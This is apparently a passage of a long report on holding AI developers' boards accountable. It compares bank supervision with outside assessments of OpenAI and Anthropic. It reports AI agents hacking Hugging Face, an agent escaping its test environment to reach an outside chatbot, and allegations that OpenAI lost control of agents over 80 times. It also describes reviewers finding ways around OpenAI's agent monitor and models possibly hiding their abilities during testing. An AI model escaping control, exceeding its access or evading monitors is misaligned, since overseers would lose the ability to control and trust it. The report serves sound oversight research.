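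Changes among the safety staff make it harder to know whom the committee could rely on. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack became public. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but that OpenAI maintains the team still exists. In October OpenAI dismissed safety staff who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Three of them published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The dismissals may have had nothing to do with what the staff found in the investigation. But a safety committee should want to hear from such people directly, and outsiders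 do not know whether this one did.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. He accuses them of misleading the public about how safely they test their models and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

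Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right and count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Some incidents may have seemed too minor to publish. To judge the board on the ninth function, accounting truthfully to outsiders, it would help to know who decided which incidents to disclose and whether the directors saw the full list.

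The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during training and gained access to an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened. If the alert was severe enough to fall under the new 30-minute rule, OpenAI missed the deadline by about an hour and a half, less than a month after announcing it.

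Bonta's complaint also says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that his office is asking anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests that it still lacks some of the records it wants.

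CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. He pointed the Associated Press to detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. His reply has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems during tests. But other companies' failures do not explain the difference between 80 and 27, or answer the complaint about records.

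A complaint sets out one side's case, and nobody has to swear to it. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but cannot yet prove at first hand. At least one detail conflicts with OpenAI's published account. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In the published account, OpenAI's own alert led it to the agents, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. The security team's logs and emails from 16 to 21 July should show which version is correct.

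No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported on the case, and neither a ruling nor a formal answer from OpenAI appears to have become public by early December. The lack of an answer means little, because defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint.

The fines are unlikely to worry OpenAI much. Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the fines would total $400,000. Courts can also count violations in ways that produce larger sums, such as one for every misled customer. The demands for a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models and for any profits it made from the alleged violations are probably more serious than the fines.

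### Who can make a company answer

Before California sued, several officials had tried less forceful ways to get answers from OpenAI. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the company about the incidents and asked for its logs. It replied on 31 August by referring him to a conference presentation, a blog post and reports that it or its investigators had already published. Casar's office called the response insufficient in a follow-up letter and complained that the logs were missing. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, objecting that OpenAI's report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

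State officials went through the same steps. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states sent OpenAI a letter in August demanding transparency. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California served one on 30 September and was in court less than seven weeks later, saying it still did not have the records.

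A company that receives a letter can choose what to send. A subpoena legally removes that choice, but the company can still answer narrowly and wait for the state to go to court. In a lawsuit, the state has more ways to get records, and its lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Few people can use any of these methods. Musk had once funded OpenAI and could afford years of litigation, while Bonta has the power of the state. Someone harmed by a model might be able to sue over the harm, but most people who only want to know whether the SSC is doing its job cannot sue.

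This evidence also arrives late. The public learned of Murati's account of the skipped safety review in May 2026, two and a half years after the board dismissed Altman. By then OpenAI had changed its legal structure and replaced most of its directors, so the testimony was more useful as history than for deciding whether to trust the board. The Hugging Face reports came faster, within about six weeks of the attack, but still only after another company had been attacked.

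Lawyers also ask about what helps their case. Musk's lawyers wanted to attack Altman's honesty and the company's change of structure, so the SSC's delays were a side issue. Bonta has more reason to ask about the committee, because he negotiated its powers and has sued the Foundation it belongs to. His lawyers could demand the SSC's minutes and question Kolter about the weeks before the attack. If OpenAI settles first, the public may never see the minutes or Kolter's answers.

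## How bank supervisors and other reviewers examine boards

Bank supervisors can read a board's minutes without having to sue for them. They work for central banks and regulators, which can demand a bank's records, restrict its business and, in the worst case, close it. Some also question directors in private or sit in on board meetings. Large British companies and English hospitals also have outside reviews of their boards, though under very different rules.

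### The Dutch central bank watches directors at work

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), concluded that banks' governance structures had often been adequate and that the trouble lay in how directors behaved within them. In 2010 it began to supervise behaviour and culture at banks, insurers and pension funds, using specialist staff and methods from psychology. DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a handbook for other supervisors, divides the work into four stages:

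1. Supervisors study the institution's situation, often because something in their routine work has worried them.
2. They decide which behaviour to look at. The standard subjects are decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics.
3. They gather evidence from documents, questionnaires, interviews and the observation of board meetings.
4. They give the board a confidential report and tell it what they expect to change.

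Interviews, minutes and observed meetings are useful in combination because each is easy to misread alone. Suppose a director tells an interviewer that an expansion plan is reckless, then says nothing while supervisors watch the board approve it. A reviewer who had only the interview would think the director independent, and the minutes would record agreement. Directors may ask more questions than usual when a supervisor is in the room, but they probably find it harder to hide who defers to whom. According to Allen & Overy's *Culture matters*, the European Central Bank also observes some board and committee meetings and has found that directors often fail to challenge each other constructively.

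By 2015 DNB had carried out 52 assessments, although its breakdown by type of institution adds up to 54. More than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems with their culture, such as a dominant chief executive with docile colleagues, or informal decisions that made the formal process irrelevant. In some cases board members lost their jobs. DNB tends to examine institutions it is already worried about, so this share can't be applied to all Dutch boards. It also looked mostly at management boards, which in the Netherlands consist of executives. Outside directors who meet a few times a year, like most of OpenAI's, may have different problems.

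Most of the evidence that the programme works comes from DNB and the people it supervises. A consultancy asked board members at nine institutions, along with experts and officials, and got positive answers, but directors have reasons not to criticise their own regulator. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* later reviewed examinations at 19 banks since 2015. According to DNB's *From reflex to reflection*, the researchers, Ingeborg Rademakers and Melanie de Waal, concluded that behaviour had improved. They had no comparable group of banks that DNB had not examined, so other changes in banking after the crisis could also explain the improvement.

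### American ratings and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has a written standard for boards. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021) applies mainly to American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. It expects an effective board to:

- oversee, approve and monitor the bank's strategy and how much risk it will accept;
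- tell managers what information the directors need;
- hold senior managers accountable for carrying out the strategy within those limits;
- support the independence of risk management and internal audit;
- make sure that its own membership and structure suit the bank's size and risks.

These attributes cover much of the board's control and strategy roles. They include little about answering to society for a mission, because the Federal Reserve's main concern is whether the bank is sound.

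Each of the largest banks has a dedicated supervisory team, according to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025). Examiners assess the board using the bank's own papers, public information and other regulators' findings. Their assessment counts toward a rating for governance and controls, one of three ratings each large bank receives. The ratings are confidential, so depositors and investors do not normally learn that examiners think a board is weak.

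The Federal Reserve's *Large Banking Organization Supervision (non-LISCC)* still listed the guidance in March 2026, but a poor rating now has milder consequences. Under the old rules, a bank whose governance was rated "Deficient-1" lost its "well managed" status and could do little to expand, even with top marks for capital and liquidity. The rules changed in November 2025, and one such rating no longer has that effect, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025) describes. That autumn, the Federal Reserve also told staff in its *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* to concentrate on the most important threats to a bank's safety. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced that text in April 2026.

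Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Its supervisors had plenty of access to the bank. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that examiners had rated the bank's governance and controls Deficient-1 the previous summer. In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the directors for failing to hold managers accountable and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

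The Federal Reserve later hired an outside firm, Starling, to look again, explaining in *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that its own staff had done the earlier review quickly and within a limited scope. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, described Starling's first findings in September 2026. According to those findings, supervisors had by March 2022 identified, or should have identified, Silicon Valley Bank's losses on securities, its dependence on uninsured deposits and its unreadiness to borrow in an emergency. They delayed acting partly because some thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly because it was unclear who could decide.

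Under Nicholson and Kiel's framework for boards, the supervisors' problem would be a lack of will and unclear authority more than a lack of information. The Federal Reserve now requires monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly promised to clarify who can stop a test.

Starling's independence is in dispute. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, senators objected that the firm appeared to have close connections to Randal Quarles, who had led a loosening of bank rules at the Federal Reserve. Bowman later reported that the review found neither the rule changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren responded that the review appeared to "rewrite history". Starling may be right, but Bowman announced its findings without releasing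 the full report, so readers could not check the reasoning.

### Six months inside Commonwealth Bank

Far more is public about the board of Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had been through a series of scandals, including the sale of unsuitable insurance and breaches of money-laundering law. In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, announced an inquiry into how the bank was run.

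APRA appointed a panel of three: John Laker, its own former chair; Jillian Broadbent, a company director; and Graeme Samuel, a former head of the competition regulator. Staff from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork. Laker had led APRA until 2014, so he had been the bank's chief supervisor for part of the five years under examination. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, list the evidence they used:

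- more than 10,000 documents, including board papers, minutes, audit reports and emails;
- more than 90 interviews, 15 of them by the panel itself with current and former directors, chief executives and other top executives;
- a survey of 61 questions, which about 6,000 of nearly 10,000 staff answered;
- 11 focus groups with about 110 managers, whom the team chose at random;
- case studies of recent incidents, and comparisons with practice at other banks.

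The board's failings were clearest on money laundering. The bank's internal auditors issued "red" reports, their most serious kind, on the subject in 2013, 2015 and 2016. The second and third repeated problems that managers had not fixed. Members of the board's audit committee did not routinely receive these reports, and hardly anyone except the chair asked for them. They relied on summaries from internal audit, which the chair helped to present. The committee did not routinely require the executives responsible for the failings to appear before it, and it got no regular figures on overdue fixes.

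The bank also had a risk committee, which shared some members with the audit committee. When the audit committee discussed the 2015 report, it did not formally ask the risk committee to consider what the findings meant for the bank. Risk committee members who were not on the audit committee could not recall receiving any red reports on the subject. Neither committee was mainly responsible for making sure that managers fixed such problems on time.

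In the invented case of the failed virus test, the directors also saw only a summary. Commonwealth Bank's directors could have got the full reports if they had asked. A rule entitling an AI developer's directors to all test results would therefore not be enough unless someone also checked that the directors read them.

The panel found that expertise could discourage questions. The risk committee's former chair and the bank's chief risk officer were respected specialists who worked closely together, and other participants came to think that the real meeting had taken place beforehand. Both specialists knew much more about financial risk than about the kinds of risk that were causing the scandals. Managers also filtered some of what they reported. For example, when they told the audit committee about an outside review of the bank's controls, they passed on essentially only the favourable parts.

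Directors and senior managers nevertheless thought well of the board. Some called the audit committee "slick" and "world class", and the board concluded in its yearly self-assessments that it worked well. But the panel judged that parts of the bank's governance fell below mature practice elsewhere. Its findings are much stronger evidence against relying on directors' own ratings than anything in Farquhar's survey of chairs, because the panel could compare the ratings with papers and minutes.

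Hindsight may have made the board look worse, because the panel knew which risks had turned into scandals, while the directors had to pick them out from many others. But three red reports on one subject are hard to miss, and the panel mostly criticized how the directors responded to warnings, not their failure to predict the trouble.

### What happened after the inquiry

APRA published the report on 1 May 2018. It also raised the bank's minimum capital requirement by A$1 billion and accepted the bank's legally enforceable promise to carry out the panel's 35 recommendations (APRA, 2018). Promontory, a consultancy, sent APRA 13 quarterly reports on the bank's progress until September 2021. APRA halved the extra capital requirement in 2020 and removed the rest once it was satisfied that the changes would last (APRA, 2022).

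Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) finds that the reforms have lasted. APRA's decision to give up its leverage is better evidence, because the bank commissioned the review and Promontory had already certified the reforms as effective. The review also warns that continued financial success can make a bank careless about other risks, which was the inquiry's main explanation for the original failures.

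APRA also asked 36 large banks, insurers and pension managers to check themselves for the same weaknesses. One was ANZ, another of Australia's biggest banks, whose history appears in APRA's *Court Enforceable Undertaking* (2025). In November 2018 ANZ reported ten main findings about its culture, accountability and governance, and later promised to address them. In 2021 an independent expert found significant progress, and in 2022 ANZ said it had completed most of the planned actions.

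In 2024, problems in ANZ's trading business led APRA to examine the bank more closely, and it found that many of the weaknesses ANZ had identified in 2018 were still there. The bank had been right about its faults and had marked most of the remedies as complete, but APRA concluded that it had never fully understood what caused the faults. APRA had required ANZ to hold an extra A$500 million of capital in 2019, and it doubled that amount in two steps, to A$1 billion by April 2025. The bank had to carry out a new review of causes and write a new plan, and an independent reviewer was still tracking its progress in May 2026, according to ANZ (2026).

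Three banks are too few to show whether an outside panel works better than a self-assessment. Commonwealth Bank, which had an outside panel and a public report, did better than ANZ, which examined itself. But National Australia Bank also started with a self-assessment and the same A$500 million capital add-on as ANZ, and APRA later removed it, as FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB's operational risk capital add-on* reports. The three cases do show that a report of completed actions is weak evidence of change, and the same would apply to an AI developer's list of improvements after an incident.

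### Board reviews in British companies and hospitals

The UK Corporate Governance Code recommends that boards review their own performance every year, and that the 350 or so largest listed companies have an outsider run the review at least every three years. Companies can depart from the Code if they explain why. Reviewers typically interview the directors and read board papers, and sometimes watch a meeting.

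The company chooses and pays the reviewer, who has no legal power to demand information. The company's annual report should name the reviewer, disclose any other connection the reviewer has with the company, and describe the outcome of the review and what the board will do about it. The reviewer's full report normally stays private, so a company can publish an accurate account of a review and still leave out the most awkward finding.

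England's National Health Service uses both commissioned reviews and inspections. Under national guidance from 2017, the trusts that run hospitals should commission an outside review of their leadership every three to five years, mainly to help them improve. The Care Quality Commission, a regulator that can demand documents and enter premises, judges whether a trust is "well led". It interviews directors and staff, then publishes a report with one of four ratings, from "inadequate" to "outstanding". The Federal Reserve, by contrast, keeps its ratings of banks confidential.

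However, a published rating can be out of date. Penny Dash's 2024 review for the British government found that the Commission carried out fewer than half as many health and social care inspections in 2023–24 as in 2019–20. A trust's leaders could all have been replaced since the inspectors last met them.

*Evaluating board effectiveness* (Nordberg and Booth, 2017) distinguishes two purposes of board reviews, improving the board and making it accountable. These can conflict because directors are more likely to admit that they did not understand a board paper if only their colleagues will hear, but investors and patients learn nothing from a private admission. British company reviews mostly favour improvement, and the Care Quality Commission's ratings favour accountability.

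### Whether examinations improve boards or predict failure

Nordberg and Booth also point out that a board's successes are hard to see from outside. If directors talk a chief executive out of a disastrous merger, there is usually no announcement. Researchers testing whether board reviews help therefore know more about what went wrong than about what directors prevented. Nordberg and Booth describe research on board evaluation as limited, even though the practice has spread from listed companies to public bodies, charities and clubs.

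Predicting failure is harder still, because weak boards are common and collapses are rare. DNB found serious problems at more than half of the boards it assessed. Suppose that 2% of the institutions it assessed later collapsed (an invented figure). Even if all of them had problem boards, fewer than 4% of the institutions with problem boards would have collapsed. Examiners' findings are therefore more useful for deciding what to repair than for forecasting which company will fail. The rating of Silicon Valley Bank's governance was a correct warning, but supervisors who took every such rating to mean that a bank was about to collapse would nearly always be wrong.

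### What gave the examiners access

Bank supervisors can examine boards partly because the law lets them demand answers. Commonwealth Bank produced its 10,000 documents voluntarily, but its regulator could have compelled it to hand over records and could have raised its costs. A reviewer without those powers might have received much less in response to the same requests.

Confidentiality also helps. DNB keeps its examples anonymous because it thinks anonymity is important for trust between supervisors and the institutions they examine. But confidentiality means outsiders have to trust the supervisor as well as the board. APRA's inquiry was a compromise, since the panel published its conclusions about the board but kept some of the staff interviews anonymous.

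Repeated visits matter because some failings are visible only over time. One red audit report could have been bad luck, and a reviewer who visited ANZ only once, in 2022, would have found that the bank had finished most of its plan.

As of December 2026, no public body appears to have all three advantages over an AI developer's board. California's attorney general comes closest, because he has an agreement with OpenAI and can issue subpoenas. But he says he still lacks records he asked for, and he has no such agreement with Anthropic. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from both companies and test their models, and it must protect their trade secrets. But it has not announced regular examinations of their boards.

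From January 2027, New York may come closer to examining AI developers' boards the way bank supervisors examine banks' boards, because the RAISE Act's new office will be part of a department that already supervises banks. The office's staff will have colleagues who know how to question directors, but the Act mainly gives the office developers' own safety documents and incident reports to work with.

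## What auditors inside AI developers can and cannot see

No public body works inside AI developers as supervisors do inside large banks. A developer can employ its own auditors or invite outside ones, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work with internal systems and unreleased models. These researchers see far more than people who score published documents. But they are there to study models, safeguards and the staff who run them, so they learn about the directors only indirectly.

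### Auditors who work for the board

Internal audit is the unit that tests a company's controls independently of management. It usually reports to the board through the audit committee, so managers should not be able to decide what the directors hear. People also use the term loosely for any check a company runs on itself, but a team that tests models and reports to the chief executive is not internal audit in the strict sense.

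Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that part-time directors need an internal audit team because executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that estimate is. In the invented case of the failed virus test, a risk officer might have written the summary that covered eleven areas, and an internal auditor should have compared it with the twelve tests in the policy.

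Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's own test results may mislead its board. The company may never have tested for some dangerous ability, or the model may behave differently during testing than in use. The people who run the tests often built the model and want to release it. A capable model might also hide what it can do. Internal auditors could question how staff choose the tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and interview people to find out whether they take the safety framework seriously or follow it only as a formality. They could also give whistleblowers a contact outside management.

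Schuett admits that internal audit adds friction, which managers racing against competitors will resent. Senior managers can also capture the auditors, for instance by controlling their budget or their next jobs, and auditors who don't understand the technology will miss bad practices. Even good auditors need directors who pay attention. Commonwealth Bank's auditors reported the money-laundering problems three times, but most of the audit committee never saw the full reports.

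Studies of ordinary companies link internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett doesn't claim that an audit team would have prevented OpenAI's 2023 crisis.

No frontier developer appears to have announced a team that audits model safety and answers to the directors, and Schuett knew of none that had one. None of the safety frameworks that SaferAI scored in December 2025 earned more than half the available marks for internal audit. Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors, as large listed companies normally do, but that is not evidence that those auditors check tests for dangerous capabilities.

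### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company undertakes to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
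- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls;
- have an independent committee of directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

The last promise matters most for the board because it gives outside auditors a way to reach the directors. It also gives the directors the task of checking whether the company fixed what the auditors found, and someone could later verify that they did so. But the clause doesn't require the committee to receive each report in full or by a certain date, and nobody is assigned to audit the committee. The internal team resembles an internal audit department, except that the accord doesn't require it to be independent of management.

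The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of its message as "police yourselves". The accord names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If that body wrote a standard for board committees, auditors could assess directors against it, but the body could equally limit its standards to model testing.

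### OpenAI's four assessors

After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the day California sued the company, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (ITPro) and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz) describe what each organisation will do.

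| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Two reports, with limitations |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards; later, perhaps, the monitoring of models | Terms not public in detail |
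| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of models' behaviour after training | Nothing about models that only OpenAI's staff use |

Apollo has six people on the work for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. That is the closest any of the four comes to the board's work, since a release decision should lead to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

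Depending on the task, the assessors can use source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and copies of models from different stages of training. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

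The rules on talking to staff are tighter. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

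Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. This rule is a reasonable protection against rumours about technical matters, which logs and data can usually settle, but it is much more restrictive for questions about the board. If a researcher told Apollo that a manager had kept a warning from the SSC, the only proof might be in committee papers that Apollo has no right to see.

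Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October think the rules make it easy to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. The three have a dispute with their former employer, but they worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation and know how such investigations work. Their objection is consistent with the terms Apollo published.

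### Anthropic's three levels of access, and Google

Anthropic made a stronger offer a month earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information.

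METR is the only evaluator on the highest of three levels. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators on the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR has similar publication rights. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This differs greatly from OpenAI's list of approved employees.

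Google seems to have nothing comparable. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make private tests of models more trustworthy. The pilot covers the models, not how the company makes decisions about them.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at whole companies. Each gave METR access to its best internal models and information on how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included confidential facts only if the companies had approved them. A safety committee should read a private report of this kind, but the public doesn't know whether any director received one.

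### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's assessment of November 2026 is the best example so far of what internal data can add. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying training, computing power and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing employees. They wanted to know how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up its research, because rapid acceleration could produce dangerous abilities before anyone was ready for them. The project began before Anthropic's embedded programme and is separate from it.

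METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this estimate. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Some employees reported being 12 times as productive with the newest model, but METR treated such answers as very weak evidence, and one person's gain in speed does not carry over to the whole company.

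Outsiders would have had trouble reaching this conclusion. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the overall rate of progress had hardly changed. The results for internal models made that argument much harder to defend.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version of the report and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

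METR's criticism of the August report rests on its comparison of the report with the internal data. The doubling that METR measured in October doesn't by itself prove the report wrong, because two months had passed and the two figures measure different things. The comparison is direct evidence on the board's ninth function, accounting truthfully to outsiders, and only someone with access could have made it. It doesn't establish that anyone meant to mislead the public.

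Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR was able to disclose that redactions had been made, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than the public should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too.

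His argument applies to the public and to competitors, but not to Anthropic's directors, who can read the full evidence without giving anything away. They can also use that evidence to decide whether the public risk report left out something important, since such an omission can trigger an outside review. METR published its review on 5 November, almost three months after the risk report. Unless the directors saw a draft earlier, they had to judge the report without METR's review for most of that time.

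Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used their own right to request an outside review of the August report. This is one of the few public facts about how they use their powers, and it is hard to interpret. They may have been satisfied, or thought a request unnecessary because METR was going to look at parts of the report anyway.

Five days after METR's findings appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. A majority of a company's directors must sign such a document, so the subject had formally reached the board by then. The signatures are weak evidence that the directors discussed it, because directors often authorise an officer to sign amendments for them.

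### Who pays, who sets the scope and who redacts

Critics object that the companies choose their own examiners. Anthropic answers that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. But AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its other research, and a company could hurt METR badly by withdrawing that access.

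METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. In May it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a poorly designed staff survey (METR, 2026). Anthropic then gave METR deeper access, and METR criticised the company again. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Its assessment mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests independence, but auditing a possible buyer could still create a conflict of interest.

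A company can also keep auditors away from awkward subjects by setting the scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents like the one involving Hugging Face, but the first phase covers a single training run, within which METR sets its own priorities. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, which helps readers see the limits of an assessment but does not widen its scope.

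Publication terms have improved since summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several ways around it, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, and METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, but neither can restore the redacted evidence.

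Developers have secrets worth protecting, and some details would help attackers, so a redaction rule is better judged by whether someone outside management still sees the full text. A board committee is the obvious candidate, and under the White House accord it should receive auditors' reports. The public record doesn't show whether the SSC read the 61 pages or asked for proof that the company had fixed the faults. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

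### Proposals for deeper audits

None of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company keeps its own safety promises. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer compare what a developer does with what its framework says. They discuss who should do the review, which information the reviewer should use, how to judge compliance and how much to publish, and offer a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each. They expect such reviews to make companies keep more of their promises, but warn that the reviews cost money, create security risks and can damage a company's reputation.

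A compliance review covers the board only where the framework assigns the board a duty. At Anthropic, a reviewer could ask for proof that the directors approved each change to the policy. A minimalist review might accept a manager's statement that they did, while a comprehensive one could ask for the board minutes and interview directors. Most frameworks contain little or nothing about a board risk committee, so a reviewer would have little to check, and a company that promised nothing about its directors could still pass.

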